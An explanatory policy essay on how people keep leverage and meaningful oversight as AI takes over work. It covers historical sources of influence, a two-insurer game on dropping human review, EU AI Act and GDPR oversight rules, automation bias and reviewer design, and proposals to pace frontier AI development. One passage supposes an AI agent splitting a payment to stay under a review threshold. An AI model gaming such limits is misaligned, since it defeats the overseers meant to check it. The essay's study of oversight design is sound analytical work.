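Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage (2014) studied 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000 and concluded that railways made mass armies possible, while later, precise long-range weapons made them less useful. Britain and the United States ended conscription in the 1960s and 1970s, yet nobody lost the vote as a result. This is good evidence that a right can outlast the need for soldiers that may have helped create it. But both states still depended on their citizens' work and taxes, so their experience doesn't show what would happen if they stopped needing those as well.

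The evidence on taxes is also mixed. Michael Ross (2004) studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that governments tended to become more democratic when taxes rose relative to the services people got in return. Higher taxes relative to income had no such effect. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil and mineral income to make governments more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that oil did make governments more authoritarian, but only from the 1970s, when they took control of oil revenue from foreign companies. If so, the effect depends on the money reaching rulers without passing through citizens' hands, which might also happen if AI companies paid most of the tax.

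### Budgets, appointments and ownership

Some forms of influence don't depend on doing the work. After 1689 the English Parliament granted the crown much of its money for limited periods, so the monarch had to keep summoning Parliament. Its refusal had force because the money ran out unless it voted to grant more.

Prussia's parliament tried to use the same power in the 1860s by refusing to approve spending on army reforms. Otto von Bismarck, the prime minister, governed without an approved budget for four years. Parliament had the right to refuse, but it couldn't cut off the government's money because officials kept collecting taxes and citizens kept paying them. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, parliament approved the spending retrospectively.

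Whoever chooses the next leaders influences many later decisions, as worker honeybees do when they feed a larva to become a queen. But workers can hold seats on a company's board without having a majority. In Germany, companies with over 2,000 employees generally have to give workers half the seats on the supervisory board, but shareholders can choose the chair, who can break ties. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021) studied smaller companies where workers held a third of the seats, and found little or no effect on wages.

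Ownership can give people influence even if they contribute no work. A majority shareholder who knows nothing about insurance can still replace an insurer's board. A right to income is weaker than a right to control. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, but they don't hold voting shares in the fund. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto.

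### If AI could do the work

If AI systems and robots could do nearly everything that people do in firms, armies and public agencies, at a lower cost, some sources of influence would hold up much better than others.

| Source of influence | What it depends on | Likely fate |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | The employer can't replace the strikers in time | Mostly lost |
| Military service | The state needs many soldiers who agree to fight | Mostly lost |
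| Taxes on wages | Wages remain a large share of income | Weakened |
| Local knowledge | Nobody else can observe the same facts | Lost for most facts, kept longest for people's own wishes |
| Control of budgets and appointments | Officials and machines carry out the decision | Could survive |
| Ownership | Courts and enforcers uphold it | Could survive, for those who own something |

An AI system might predict what a programmer meant by a request more accurately than a colleague could, but the programmer knows their own wishes and can still correct it. Such knowledge gives people influence only over systems built to ask them or to act on their corrections.

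The sources in the last two rows last longest because they don't require people to be better or cheaper than machines. They do require obedience, which may be harder to secure once machines do the enforcing. Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer (2023), in *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement*, point out that enforcers strong enough to punish cheats may also be strong enough to take what they like from the people they protect. In their model, enforcers can keep each other honest through a reputation system, in which they punish any enforcer who fails to do the job. This system would be less reliable if all the enforcers were copies of one AI model with the same blind spots.

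Older forms of leverage also helped to protect formal rights. A government that ignored a court or an election had to worry that workers would strike and soldiers would refuse to shoot. Without that threat, the power of voters and shareholders would depend more on the systems that carry out their instructions. People would therefore be better off if they secured control over those systems while institutions still needed their work, as the dockworkers did with their contract.

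Much like a mitochondrion, a claims handler whose signature the law requires is necessary to the process but may have no say in what it does. To be in charge, the handler, or somebody who answers to the people affected, would need the power to stop payments, change the agents' instructions and replace the agents. That kind of power doesn't depend on processing claims, since a shareholder can have it without reading any.

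## Can rules keep human decisions binding when rivals could move faster without them?

A firm that lets people stop its AI agents may lose business to a rival that doesn't. Suppose two insurers each earn $10 million a year when both have people review claims. If one drops review, it can pay claims faster and charge less, so it takes customers from the other. If both drop it, neither gains customers, and both pay for more mistakes. The table shows yearly profits in millions of dollars, with insurer A's first.

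| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| A drops review | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

A earns 2 million more by dropping review, whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both therefore drop it and earn 8 million, although both would prefer 10 million.

A rule that binds both insurers solves this if breaking it costs more than 2 million on average. If a regulator catches one violation in ten, the penalty has to exceed 20 million. But an insurer can have reviewers keep signing decisions without judging them, which is much harder to detect. If that saves nearly as much money and only one violation in a hundred is discovered, the penalty has to approach 200 million.

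Insurers that expect to compete for years might keep human review without a law. Suppose each keeps review until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. Dropping review first gains an insurer 2 million this year but costs it 2 million in every later year, so keeping review pays if next year's profit is worth at least half as much to the firm as this year's. However, this works only if each insurer notices when the other stops, and neither can easily see whether the other's reviewers are thinking about their decisions.

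The table also assumes that the insurers bear the losses from their own mistakes. If patients bear them instead, both insurers may earn more without review and oppose the rule. The case for a rule then rests on the harm to patients. If review catches almost no mistakes, there is no case for the rule.

### When firms already have reason enough

An insurer needs no special rule to keep review if dropping it would cost more than 2 million in lost customers, court awards or higher premiums for its own insurance. From 1866, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured, which gave factory owners a reason to look after them before most states required it. Courts can give companies a similar financial reason to be careful with AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars because its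 chatbot had given wrong advice about fares.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, prefers product liability to a system of official approvals, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). New EU rules that take effect on 9 December 2026 make manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software, so an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. The rules cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, such as when an insurer wrongly refuses to pay a patient's claim.

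Liability also deters a firm only up to the value of what it owns. A company worth 50 million dollars can't lose more than that, even if its AI could do a billion dollars of damage. Customers, insurers and courts are therefore most likely to protect human review where mistakes are visible, victims can trace them to the firm, and the firm can pay for the damage.

### What the law requires of the person

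Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare prior approval to a gate, and monitoring with a power of veto to a switch. A law that requires prior approval prevents bypass, but a doctor can satisfy it by clicking without reading. If the law instead requires monitoring with a power of veto, people may never use the veto.

The EU's AI Act mostly requires that people be able to intervene in high-risk AI systems. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, suppliers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, spot malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose competent, trained overseers with enough authority. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires that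 a person be able to override the system, not that a person be present. The article also doesn't require oversight to affect outcomes, so overseers who could intervene but never do might still satisfy it.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the EU AI Act requires two qualified people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control.

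Most of these duties don't apply yet. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one standard by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only bought time, and that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* expects that until late 2027 contracts will settle whether a human fallback is real, if anything does.

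*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's duty on awareness of this bias is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on suppliers neglects the design and working conditions that cause overreliance.

Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. Regulators don't accept a token reviewer. The World Economic Forum explains that the reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data.

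In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice moved closer to judging human oversight by its effect. A bank had refused somebody a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Involving a bank employee is therefore not enough to rule out an automated decision, though the court didn't specify how much influence the employee must have. Earlier that year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had found that Uber staff played little more than a symbolic part in blocking several drivers accused of fraud. These rulings show that courts can examine whether a person had a real part in a decision, but only after somebody sues.

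The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows organisations to automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Human involvement has to be "meaningful", which is a demanding test, but for most decisions the Act no longer requires any unless the affected person asks. Reviewers will see few cases if people rarely ask, as Cigna expected of its patients.

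Some US states have written stricter rules for health insurers. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a doctor or other qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and that person must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent judgement, so batch signing of the kind ProPublica described at Cigna would violate it.

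Both laws require a person to be present and describe what that person must do, which is better than requiring only a signature. Neither requires insurers to show how often doctors disagree with the software. State insurance laws also generally can't regulate health plans in which employers pay workers' medical bills themselves, and those plans cover most Americans who get health insurance through work.

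### Does requiring oversight make matters worse?

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can do harm. Green examined 41 of them and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. An agency can then defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it. That person may also get the blame when the algorithm fails, a danger that Gaube and colleagues mention too.

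*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Yiling Chen (2019) in which participants read case files on criminal defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. People who saw the score still made less accurate predictions than the algorithm alone, and the score raised their estimates of risk more for Black defendants than for white ones. The participants were online workers, so judges might do better or worse.

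Green would require agencies to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit the evidence to democratic review. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to automate, as Europe's aviation regulator did with single-pilot flights.

The child protection workers in Allegheny County are the best counterexample, because they often overrode scores that were wrong. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux replied to Green's concerns. He accepted that overseers are fallible but argued that institutions can be designed to compensate, for example by requiring overseers to justify their decisions, or by having them decide in groups and serve limited terms. Neither reply justifies a law based on the assumption that people will catch errors, with no requirement to check whether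 they do.

### Five ways to use a reviewer's time

Requiring a person to approve every case may not be the safest rule, because people are poor at finding things that rarely occur. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did.

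Suppose an insurer makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. Of the 10,000 decisions, 1,000 are hard to reverse, such as refusals to pay for urgent surgery, and an error in one of these costs 20,000 dollars. An error in any other decision costs 250 dollars. If reviewers catch 70 per cent of the errors in the files they read, the designs compare as follows.

| What reviewers read | Files read | Average loss prevented |
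|---|---|---|
| Every case | 10,000 | $155,750 |
| A random tenth | 1,000 | $15,575 |
| Every case that is hard to reverse | 1,000 | $140,000 |

Reading only the cases that are hard to reverse prevents 90 per cent as much loss as reading every case, with a tenth of the work. It may prevent more, since reviewers with ten times as many files would probably tire and catch fewer errors.

However, a threshold gives people a reason to stay just under it. Ján Palguta and Filip Pertold (2017) found in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* that Czech public contracts clustered just below the values at which officials had to hold more open competitions. An AI agent with a 1,000-dollar limit could likewise split a 1,500-dollar payment in two, so the limit should apply to related actions combined. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then reviewing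 the whole batch, which would make splitting easier to see.

Adding a random sample covers the cases below the threshold, and the prospect of an inspection can change behaviour. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 Indonesian village road projects and found that raising the chance of a government audit from 4 per cent to certainty reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points. The prospect of an audit can also influence the managers who configure software, even if the software itself does not respond to it.

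Compulsory delays can work when they give somebody time to reconsider. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin (2017) estimated in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* that making buyers wait reduced gun homicides by about 17 per cent. Much shorter delays may help people who work with AI. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people wait for an AI's advice, ask for it or decide first without it. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. But people liked the most effective designs least, so a firm free to choose might remove them.

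None of these designs helps if reviewers can no longer do the work themselves. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for detecting growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4 per cent of the time before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes may explain some of the fall. The result supports the World Economic Forum's proposal that institutions require regular practice without AI, though the study didn't test whether practice prevents the loss of skill.

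The evidence for practice on planted errors is stronger. In later experiments, Wolfe's group found that people were better at finding rare targets after practising on short bursts of images with many targets and getting feedback on each answer. Planted errors can therefore train reviewers as well as test them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest that reviewers who miss planted errors should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also warn that managers could misuse the results to judge employees' performance, and that people may learn to pass the test without reviewing any better.

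Regulators could plant errors too. In 2015, undercover US government testers got mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, ABC News reported, and the head of the screening agency lost the job. The screeners had all been present, and the failure was exposed only by testing whether they caught anything. Similar tests of insurers would make it much easier to detect reviews that are only a formality, so the penalty in the two-firm game wouldn't need to approach 200 million dollars.

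### A compulsory wait for AI companies

AI companies face a version of the same game over the whole industry's pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed US legislation to slow them all down. Its most unusual element is meant to prevent a chain in which each AI model builds its successor without human involvement. A company that finishes a model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to help build the next. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.

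Like a market-wide trading halt, the wait doesn't itself require a human decision. Amodei would combine it with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block training or release. Those measures would give people evidence and the authority to act on it.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days after every improvement would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts by the AI Futures Project, a group that favours a much stronger slowdown. The effect is limited because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

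Where a delay falls matters as much as its length. Anthropic recently postponed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued. Anthropic has also promised to try a 14-day version of the waiting period on its own. If it continued the practice, Lifland expects delays of about two weeks for research and four for white-collar work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day promise to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

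Amodei believes one company's example can start a "Race to the Top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. That could change companies' incentives, but the evidence is one executive's experience, and Amodei still wants a law that binds everyone. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the leading companies signed a voluntary accord in September, and that no new laws had followed by December.

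Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Sacks argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while makers of small custom models can't. Audits costing 20 million dollars a year would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company with sales of 20 billion dollars, but half that of a start-up with sales of 40 million.

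This is a serious objection to the audits and evaluators if the law applies them widely. It is a weaker objection to the waiting period, which would apply to companies that advance the frontier and let those behind catch up. Much depends on who defines the frontier. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, and a law that covered those models would impose the costs Sacks describes.

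Sacks would rely more on liability. Amodei wants regulation too, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. No company could pay for the damage from the worst accidents Amodei has in mind, so the threat of a lawsuit would not deter companies enough.

A US law would still leave countries competing with each other. Amodei opposes a general pause because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first, but he wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping controls on chip exports. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, because making advanced AI safe may take many years and the US lead is much shorter. If Lifland's estimates are roughly right, a country would need a lead of more than about five months to follow a 90-day rule alone and stay ahead. To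 wait for years, it would need its rivals' agreement.
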